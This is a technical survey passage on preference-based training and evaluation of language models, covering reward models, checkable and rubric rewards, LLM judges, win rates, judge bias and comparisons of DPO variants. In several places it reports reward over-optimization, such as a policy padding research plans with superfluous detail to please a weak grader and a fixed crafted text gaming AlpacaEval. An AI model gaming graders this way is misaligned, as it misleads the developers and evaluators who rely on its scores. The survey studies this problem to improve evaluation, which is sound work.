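Most developers use human preferences alongside other training signals. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes current training as a combination of demonstrations, preferences, checkable rewards and feedback from interaction. These usually come in stages, but a reward model can also learn from demonstrations and preferences at the same time.

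Zeng and colleagues show how by treating an example answer as a choice. They assume that the expert who wrote it behaves like the best policy for some hidden score r. From the solution to the shared objective, the log-probability of the expert's answer is

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Training chooses the scores that maximize this. Raising every answer's score equally doesn't help, because Z(x) rises too. The expert's answer has to score higher than the other answers the policy would be likely to give, so each example works like a comparison between the expert and the policy. A team can add this term to the Bradley-Terry loss and fit one reward model to both kinds of data. The model then learns what good answers look like from the examples, and the comparisons help it rank answers that no expert would write. Z(x) is again the difficulty, because it covers every possible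 answer and has to be estimated from samples.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace both the human labels and the reward model. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code, and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The policy has to succeed sometimes, because under GRPO it learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails. With groups of eight, a policy that succeeds on 1% of attempts gets at least one success in only about 8% of groups.

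In *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. They could do each operation almost perfectly, but solved none of 150 test problems that chained two to four operations, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, while the third solved 48%. Before reinforcement learning, the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

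SFT on just 100 worked chains made a large difference. One of the models that had learned nothing then went from 6% to 45% with reinforcement learning. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts also rose, from 18% to 48%, so training did more than make common solutions more frequent. Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or brings out old ones depends on what the model can do at the start. This seems right, and it suggests that good examples and checkable rewards are more complements than alternatives.

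People still choose the problems and write the tests. A policy can also get full reward for a correct answer that it guessed or reached through bad reasoning. Checks give every correct answer the same reward, so if eight solutions are correct but only one is clear, a check does not favor the clear one, whereas a comparison would.

### Rubrics for work without a right answer

Research plans have no single correct answer, but they can be graded against a list of criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan for each goal should meet. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of its criteria repeated requirements in the goal, such as full automation, while others covered things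 the goal left out, such as deciding when to stop revising.

The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model saw the criteria as well and graded the plan. It counted a criterion as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, for example on being specific and justifying each choice. The reward was

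reward = (criteria satisfied / total criteria) − penalty

where the penalty was 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or broke the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfied six of ten criteria earned 0.6, or −0.4 if it was too long. The researchers then trained the policy with GRPO.

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans for 100 goals that the model wrote before and after training, with three experts per goal and 225 hours of work in total. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the plans' average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. But the trained model won only 36% of comparisons on feasibility and 44% on clarity, because its plans had become more complicated.

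The grader did not detect this. Its scores kept rising throughout training, including on cost and effort, while a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, rated the plans as increasingly inefficient. After about 120 steps, the two models' overall scores also diverged, as the policy added superfluous detail that seemed to raise the weaker grader's scores. The team used the version from step 100. So a rubric doesn't prevent over-optimization, and someone still needs a better judge to decide when to stop training.

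Both parts of the marking scheme were useful. In tests with a smaller policy, Claude 4 Sonnet judged that plans satisfied 29.7% of criteria after the full training, 20.9% without the goal-specific criteria and 19.8% without the general guidelines. The starting model scored 12.0%. Training on better examples does not always improve a model. SFT on model-written summaries of the papers' own solutions lowered the starting model's score to 3.4%, even though the summaries themselves scored 24.1%. The model picked up their style and began to ignore explicit requirements.

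Rubrics replace the human comparisons used for training, but they draw on a great deal of earlier human judgement in the papers and guidelines. They also break quality into parts, and the experts, comparing outputs side by side, caught a fault that the grader had rewarded when marking item by item. This is probably the best reason to keep collecting some preferences.

### The approaches side by side

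| Approach | Input | Main cost | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and online training | Comparisons, plus prompts for new answers | Raters' time; computing to write and score answers | Training follows the policy's current mistakes | The policy can exploit the reward model's errors |
| DPO and its variants | A fixed set of pairs, or single ratings for KTO | Collecting pairs; fairly little computing | Simple and stable | Pairs go out of date and can teach unwanted habits |
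| Written feedback | Critiques, corrections or users' replies | Expert time, unless users or models write it | Gives the reason for a judgement | The model must be able to use the critique |
| A few good examples | From under a hundred to a few thousand answers | Skilled writing and editing | Teaches style and format quickly | Says little about what to avoid; reasoning often needs more data |
| Written principles | A document and a model to apply it | Drafting and testing; computing to generate data | Easy to inspect and revise | Repeats the judging model's errors consistently |
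| Checkable rewards | Problems with known answers or tests | Building the checks; computing for many attempts | Exact and cheap to repeat | Needs a check and at least occasional success |
| Rubrics | Criteria for each prompt and a model to grade with them | Producing criteria; computing for grading | Extends item-by-item checks to open-ended work | The policy can learn to please a weak grader |

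## How gains are measured, and how far the measures can be trusted

Most gains reported so far are win rates or scores on tasks with known answers. A win rate depends on who judges the answers, which prompts they see and which model supplies the competing answers, so two win rates of 60% can mean different things.

### Asking people

In the most direct test, raters read a prompt and two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and say which answer is better. The answers appear in random order, in case raters favour whichever they read first. Ties usually count as half a win:

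win rate = (wins + ½ · ties) / prompts

Suppose a model wins on 140 of 300 prompts, ties on 60 and loses on 100. Its win rate is 57% if each tie counts as half a win, but its answers are at least as good as the other model's on 67% of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues reported the second kind of figure for LIMA, so its 65% against DaVinci003 isn't directly comparable with ordinary win rates.

Human ratings are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues' study, for example, used 225 hours of expert time. Raters also often prefer longer answers.

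Public voting sites collect human judgements without paying for them. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site uses the votes to fit a Bradley-Terry score for each model, then ranks the models by score. But few voters will check a factual claim, and a research team with twenty versions of a small model can't expect enough votes for each. Researchers mostly use the site's ranking to check whether cheaper tests put models in the same order.

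### AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

The cheaper tests use an LLM judge and a fixed set of prompts. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and for each one the judge compares the new model's answer with a fixed baseline model's, by default a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists three official results: the average probability the judge assigns to the new model's answer being better, the share of outright wins, and a win rate adjusted for answer length.

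Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts. In its standard form, the judge writes its own answer first, then reasons about the two answers and picks one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It does this twice for each prompt, with the order of the two answers reversed the second time. Yorke (2026) explains in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win.

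LLM judges tend to prefer long answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the usual remedy, which is to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. The benchmark fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) gives it in this form:

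P(new model wins) = σ( α · tanh(Δℓ) + β · d + γ ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here Δℓ is the difference in length on a standard scale, d is the difficulty of the prompt, and γ is the advantage that neither explains. The tanh function levels off, so an extremely long answer gets little more credit than a very long one. After fitting α, β and γ, the program sets Δℓ to 0 for every prompt and averages the predicted probabilities.

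Suppose α is 1, tanh(Δℓ) is 0.5 on every prompt, and the other two terms are 0. The new model then wins σ(0.5), or about 62%, of the comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 50% because its whole lead came from length.

According to *RainbowPO* (2024), length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. The adjustment deals only with length, so headings, bold type and a confident tone can still help an answer win comparisons. It may also correct too much. If a model's longer answers are better because they cover more, the regression can attribute part of that advantage to length.

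### Luck and headroom

Even a perfect judge would leave some luck in the choice of prompts. For a win rate p on n prompts, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 805 ) = 0.018

or 1.8 points at a 50% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. A 95% interval then runs from about 46.5% to 53.5%. With 100 prompts, as in many human evaluations, the standard error is 5 points.

The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. If their results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points. In practice both models answer the same prompts, which reduces the error. If they get the same verdict on 70% of prompts, the standard error is about 1.9 points, and a difference of less than 4 points could easily be luck. Kleine Buening and colleagues' gains of 0.9 and 1.4 points for two Olmo models are well below that.

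This calculation ignores differences between training runs. A second run with another random seed might produce a better or worse model, and many papers are based on only one run. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that all their results come from single runs.

Scores on AlpacaEval 2 are also closer to the maximum than they used to be. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026), Qi, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters against a reward model. They used GRPO and their own method, DPPO, which limits how much probability an update moves rather than the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities.

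| Qwen3-4B | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| After GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| After DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

This model is small yet beats the opponent four times out of five, which suggests that the opponent is now too weak to separate good models well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an improvement that raises a win rate from 50% to 60% would raise one of 80.9% to only 86.4%. The reported score is also slightly inflated, because Qi and colleagues chose this version of the model after seeing that later versions did worse on the same benchmark.

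The table also shows how much the length adjustment affects the results. GRPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 17.7 points but the raw win rate by only 2.8. Most of the length-controlled gain comes from doing as well as before with answers little more than half as long. That may be a real improvement, but it differs from writing answers that the judge prefers much more often.

A very high score doesn't require a useful model. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program that returned the same specially crafted text for every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, well above the Qwen model. Choosing a stronger opponent can restore some room for scores to rise, but the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Arena-Hard v2.0 uses o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

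### Tasks with known answers

Other tests don't use preferences. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes scoring the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500 with a program that checks only the final number and ignores differences in format. Anyone can repeat the test, and a wrong answer gets no credit for being well written.

These tests also have faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that people who inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions judged about 30 invalid. About one was ambiguous, another had the wrong answer in the key, and the rest had faults in the automatic grading. The larger limitation is that these tests need an answer key, and most of what people ask a chatbot doesn't have one.

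### The argument for win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that some form of win rate is the only defensible measure for a team that has nothing but preference data. They start from two requirements.

The first applies when there is one prompt, and the model and its opponent each have only one possible answer. The measure should then go up whenever the judge becomes more likely to prefer the model's answer. The second is that each case should count in proportion to how common it is. If a model gives one kind of answer 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time, its score should be 0.9 times the score for the first kind plus 0.1 times the score for the second. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of the opponent's answers.

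Zhang and Ranganath prove that a measure meets both requirements only if it has the form

E[ h( P(y preferred to y₀ | x) ) ]

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, y₀ is the opponent's answer, and h is any strictly increasing function. The second requirement forces the measure to be an average over single cases, and the first determines what to average. With h(p) = p, it is the ordinary win rate.

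The result rules out some popular measures. Researchers often check how many preference pairs in a fixed dataset a policy ranks correctly, but a policy can rank two answers correctly without ever generating either. The DPO loss can improve while bad answers outside the dataset become more likely. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend using win rate instead to choose between saved versions of a DPO-trained model. Average reward is not ruled out if the Bradley-Terry model is true, because it then equals a win rate with h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), plus a constant.

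The paper's slogan is that everything should be understood through win rate, but its theorem leaves open which form of win rate to use. Suppose judges prefer model A's answer with probability 0.6 on every prompt, and model B's with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.15 on the other half. A leads by 60% to 57% on ordinary win rate, but B leads by 1.43 to 0.41 with the logarithmic h. Both measures satisfy the theorem, so a team still has to decide whether a near-certain win should count for more than a likely one.

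Win rate also depends on the opponent. Preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so a better win rate against GPT-4 Turbo doesn't guarantee a win head to head. Most importantly, the theorem takes the judge's preferences as given. If the judge likes confident falsehoods, a model can raise its win rate by producing them. A test with an answer key uses information that isn't in the preference data, and the proof doesn't make that information less relevant.

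### Do judges reward style?

The best-known case against LLM judges, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), asked judges on Arena-Hard for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the models tested, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judge gave all six verdicts together, so its overall impression may have shaped its verdict on style. Safety scores also hardly varied between most of the models.

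Their second experiment is more convincing. They altered one model's answers and measured how far its Arena-Hard score fell:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone, same facts | 96% |

The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model even by 2024 standards. The result is still striking because the judge's instructions listed correctness among the criteria.

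Feuer and colleagues then built SOS-Bench (short for "Substance Outweighs Style") out of 19 existing tests, with 152,380 questions in all. Every question has a known answer, and the tests cover world knowledge, following instructions and safety. They used it to measure what DPO added to three Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, each of which had gone through SFT on a different dataset:

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety |
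|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judged score rose in all three DPO runs and more than doubled in two. The only other large change was the Magpie model's gain in safety, and knowledge scores fell slightly in every run. The runs all used the same collection of about 60,000 prompts, so other preference data might give better results.

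SFT made more difference than DPO. Across public datasets, the number of SFT examples was the best predictor of all three SOS-Bench scores, but not of the Arena-Hard score. The figures only partly support Feuer and colleagues' further conclusion that varied data beat specialised data, even in the subject the specialised data covered. Training on MetaMath's 400,000 mathematics examples gave a mathematics score of 3.3, compared with 10.7 for Bagel, a general dataset of 4 million examples. But Numina-CoT, a mathematics dataset of 860,000 examples, gave 13.0. The datasets differ in source and quality as well as size, so the link between size and scores doesn't prove that adding examples to any one of them would help.

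Among eight leading models, scores on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, but only 0.40 and 0.51 with two broad collections of known-answer tests. The human votes matched those collections more closely, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65, but still diverged from them. Replacing the LLM judge with human voters would therefore probably close only part of the gap between Arena-Hard and known-answer tests.

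### Judges that favour their relatives

Many teams train on answers written by a strong model and then use the same model as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this inflates the results. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers used SFT to train a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

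For each pair of students, the leakage score compares the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher with the average of what it gets from both teachers:

leakage = (win rate from own teacher − average) / average

and then averages the result over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

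With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger Qwen student gave the same pattern. Both of the affected pairs include Gemini, so the size of the effect clearly depends on which models are involved. It also depends on how closely the judge is related to the teacher and on the training method:

| Condition (GPT-4o and Gemini, Mistral student) | Leakage score |
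|---|---|
| Judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| Judge from the same series as the teacher | 8.9% |
| Judge from an older series by the same company | 2.8% |
| DPO on the teacher's preferences, instead of SFT on its answers | 5.2% |
| Teacher's answers shown as examples in the prompt, no training | −2.7% |

The low figure for DPO is reassuring for this field, but the teacher in that test only chose between answers the student had written. DPO could well leak more when the pairs contain the teacher's own answers.

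The judges seem to respond to style without recognising its source. When Li and colleagues tested whether the judges could recognise their own students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their characteristic style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting reduced it nearly as much.

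The leakage score measures only how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students, so it can't be used to tell which judge is right. Li and colleagues therefore also used pairs with human labels, in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other answer.

Results from Tsai and colleagues suggest how much of a training gain might depend on using the same model as teacher and judge. In their main runs, GPT-4o wrote model answers, rated the student's own answers and judged the final result. Over three rounds of training, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. When Llama 3.1 70B did the rating instead, the gain was 62% as large. For a Mistral student, the gain was 82% as large when a larger Mistral model replaced GPT-4o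 as the rater. Most of the improvement therefore remained when the judge and teacher were different models. The rest may be leakage, or GPT-4o may be a better teacher.

### How newer judges compare with people

The judges in these studies are now old. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wide range of later judges on three collections of labelled pairs. HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference record which answers people preferred, while most of the labels in RewardBench 2 depend on whether an answer is correct, safe or on topic.

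| Judge | HelpSteer3 | PPE-Preference | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 60.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 64.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 62.7% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 68.7% | 93.1% |

On the human preferences, some of the strongest models of 2025 beat a 4-billion-parameter model by only 2 to 8 points, probably because the labels are noisy. If a rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, as the agreement among InstructGPT's raters suggested, even a perfect judge would match a single rater only 84% of the time. Better models therefore won't bring agreement close to 100%, and a model that scores in the high seventies may be nearly as good as one rater.

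An agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes cancel out. Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, while mistakes that favour one model can push it in either direction. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge would give the same verdict twice.

Yorke tested this second point in October 2026. She had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts three times, with the judge's randomness setting at zero. The three runs gave similar scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but between one run and another, the result on 21.2% of prompts changed among win, tie and loss. These changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Close calls changed most often, with about 43% of tied prompts changing but only around 5% of those with a clear winner.

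Changing the judge or its instructions could have a larger effect. Telling the judge to put accuracy first moved the score by half a point but changed the result on 26.9% of prompts. Asking for a verdict without reasoning lowered the score by 4 points and raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. In a separate test, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge barely changed the score but changed 38.3% of the results.

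So an LLM judge can be consistent enough to compare two models and still be a poor source of labels for single prompts, yet many teams use it to label single prompts when they build preference pairs. Rankings are also unstable. In the three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models because several neighbours had nearly the same score.

The problems with LLM judges have partial remedies. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were especially inconsistent on pairs of similar quality, and that explicit rubrics and longer reasoning helped. Combining several judges may also help. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), a learned combination of ten judges, each with its own criterion, explained 58% of the variation in ratings, compared with 50% for a simple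 average and 35% for the best single judge. However, the ratings came from personas played by a language model, so it is not yet known how well this works for human raters.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A team can also accept that its judge is biased, measure the bias on a small sample and subtract it. Suppose a judge gives a new model a 60% win rate over the old one on 805 prompts. People then compare the two models' answers to 100 further prompts of the same kind, and the judge does too:

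| | People prefer new model | People prefer old model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers new model | 42 | 16 |
| Judge prefers old model | 8 | 34 |

The judge agrees with people on 76 of the 100 prompts, which is typical. When people prefer the new model, the judge agrees 84% of the time; call this q₁. When they prefer the old one, it agrees 68% of the time; call this q₀. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the win rate that such a judge will report on average, if people's true win rate is π:

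judge's win rate = π · q₁ + (1 − π) · (1 − q₀)

If people are evenly split, this judge gives the new model a win rate of 58%. If people prefer the new model 80% of the time, the judge gives it only 74%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the point at which the bias changes direction, (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 67% here. The judge overstates the new model's win rate when the true rate is below that point and understates it when the true rate is above.

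The simplest correction is prediction-powered inference. The version in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) takes the new model's win rate on the large sample, as scored by the judge, and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample. In the labelled sample, the judge preferred the new model 58 times and people preferred it 50 times, so the error is 8 points and the corrected win rate is 60 − 8 = 52%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises that the result is unbiased no matter how biased the judge is.

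It is much less certain than the original figure, though. The variance has one part for each sample:

0.6 × 0.4 / 805 + (0.24 − 0.08²) / 100 = 0.0026

where 0.24 is the rate of disagreement. The standard error is the square root, 5.1 points. The 100 human labels alone would have given 50% with a standard error of 5.0 points, so in this case the 805 LLM verdicts have added nothing.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives the judge a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how informative it is. The best weight here is about 0.47, which makes the estimate 50 + 0.47 × (60 − 58), or 51%, with a standard error of 4.3 points. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 133 of them, so the judge has saved the team 33 labels. If the judge had disagreed with people on only 10 prompts in 100, with the same 8-point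 bias, even the simple correction would have had a standard error of 3.5 points, the same precision as about 200 human labels.

Either way, the corrected result can't be distinguished from a tie, despite the headline figure of 60%. Few papers make the correction, perhaps because the corrected interval is often wider than the gain, as it is here. Very small samples don't work well, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* requires at least 15 labels before its software will report a result.

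The labelled sample has to include outputs from the models under test, because a judge's bias can differ from one pair of models to another. For the same reason, a correction measured early in training may no longer hold once the policy has learned to produce outputs that the judge scores highly. In Li and colleagues' test with human labels, adjusting GPT-4's scores using held-out data reduced its bias towards related models from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Changing the instructions did not reduce the bias, which was 18.3 points.

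### Testing reward models

Researchers can test a reward model in a similar way before training a policy with it. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Six categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the last category, if a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score every correct colour above any wrong answer, without strongly preferring one correct colour over another.

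Malik and colleagues checked whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is. For best-of-N, they drew 16 answers per prompt from a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters and let each of 113 reward models pick one. The average quality of the picks on seven benchmarks correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

They then trained the same policy with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Reward models with low scores gave worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good ones. These policies roughly matched a DPO-trained version, which averaged 60.3 on the team's benchmarks, compared with 54.1 before preference training. Some of the top-scoring reward models gave much worse policies. Those reward models had started from a different model line than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tülu, or had learned from pairs with a different mix of prompts.

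Best-of-N is close to the benchmark task because the policy stays fixed and the reward model only has to rank a handful of its answers. In reinforcement learning the policy changes, so errors on answers that were once rare start to matter, as does the reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied. Part of the contrast between best-of-N and PPO may also come from the study's design. The PPO test had far fewer reward models, and Malik and colleagues reported the best version from each run, which hides any later decline. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model line, rather than downloading the highest-scoring model.

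Lai and colleagues found a more worrying case among reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks, such as 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3. Each was then used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy's average score on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

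The difference was in the reasons, the same weakness that Wang and colleagues found in their judges. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and the other is clinical, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but because it has bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement may learn to write more bullet points. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, and Qwen3-14B for 40%. Lai and colleagues therefore count a choice as a success only if the reasons are right as well:

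fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct choices with unsound reasons)

This gives 31% (0.747 × 0.41) for RRM-32B and 44% for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models used for training, accuracy correlated with the trained policy's average score at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while fidelity correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96.

Those last figures are probably too good to hold up in general. They come from a handful of reward models whose accuracies on HelpSteer3 were all between about 73% and 76%, and accuracy can't predict much when it hardly varies. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them. It scored best on this test, with unsound reasons for at most 5.6% of its correct choices, as one would expect when a model assesses output from its own model family. The collapse with RRM-32B doesn't depend on these problems,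 and it is reason enough to try a reward model in a short training run, with outside tests, before relying on its benchmark score.

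## Whether the choice of training method matters

Many papers introduce a training method that beats DPO by a few points. Scores depend so much on the judge, the opposing model and chance that such a lead means little without a controlled comparison that changes only the method. In the few such comparisons that now exist, training on newly generated answers helped, but no loss function was consistently best.

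### Why separate papers can't be compared

Gains over DPO reported in different papers are hard to compare, because the papers probably ran DPO on different models with different data. If one paper reports that method A beats DPO by 4 points and another reports that method B beats it by 6, B isn't necessarily better than A.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with HyPO, a new method that changes how DPO uses the reference model. The researchers trained both methods from the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B, for one pass on the same public preference dataset, and compared the results on AlpacaEval. Both used the same learning rate and β, copied from the DPO recipe for Zephyr, an earlier chat model. This is a fair test of the two losses at those settings, but either method might do better with settings of its own, and their ranking might change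 on another model.

Methods are hard to tune equally because some have more settings than others. *SimPER* (2025) counts one setting for DPO and for IPO, two for SimPO and three for KTO, leaving aside shared ones such as the learning rate. Trying three values of each setting takes 3 runs for DPO, 9 for SimPO and 27 for KTO. Extra runs also tend to raise the best score by chance. If nine combinations of values are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the nine will be about 3 points above a typical run. A team that keeps the best of nine runs of its own method and runs DPO once can therefore report a 3-point gain when there is no real difference.

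### Eight methods at four sizes

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tried to remove these differences by running every method in the same software. The study took about 240 training runs and cost roughly $705 in computing. The main comparison covered eight methods on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The data came from GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, with no human preferences. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, the offline preference methods used pairs built from the model's answers, and three versions of GRPO used fresh attempts. The main test was the share of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that a model answered correctly in the required format:

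| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO (best version) | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the best version of GRPO scored 19.3 points higher than SimPO, which came last among the methods in the table. At 7 billion, SimPO came first and SFT last. Li concludes that how methods rank on small models doesn't predict how they rank on larger ones.

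The two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, and the lower-scoring one failed outright. They differ from the best version mainly in whether the loss works on single tokens or whole answers. Results here therefore vary more among versions of online reinforcement learning than between DPO and IPO.

### How solid the reversal is

SimPO's low scores on small models may come from its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5. ModelScope's *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm*, a guide to one training package, gives the usual range for β as 2.0 to 2.5, with a default margin of 1.0. SimPO reaches its margin when

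β × (average log-probability per token of the chosen answer − that of the rejected answer) = margin

With the guide's defaults, the two averages have to differ by 0.5, so a typical token in the chosen answer must be about 1.6 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. With Li's settings they have to differ by 5, which means a factor of 148. A sensible policy is unlikely to reach that difference, so training keeps widening the gap, and SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves. A β of 0.1 is normal for DPO, but it has a very different effect in a loss that averages over tokens.

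SimPO ranked first at 7 billion parameters only under the strict check, where it led DPO by just 2 points, about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Under a more lenient check that accepts other answer formats, DPO led with 85.0% and SimPO came fourth of five with 81.0%. The evidence for SFT's decline is stronger, since it was the best offline method at 1.5 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion under both checks. The 3-billion-parameter results mostly reflect answer format. Before training, that model found the right answer to 62.9% of the problems but wrote only 10.7% in the required form.

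Unlike the main runs on smaller models, the 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest. Li compared LoRA with full training at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but never ran full training on the largest model.

Because of a software fault, changing the random seed didn't change the order of the data, so repeated runs came out identical. After fixing the fault, Li reran the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters, where DPO's score fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. Li also reran some at 3 billion but none at 7 billion, the largest size, so each result in the last column amounts to a single run.

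### Twenty variants of DPO and the problem of many tests

The second part of the study compared ordinary DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds for each. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. This is the best evidence so far that new loss functions add little, although it doesn't rule out small improvements.

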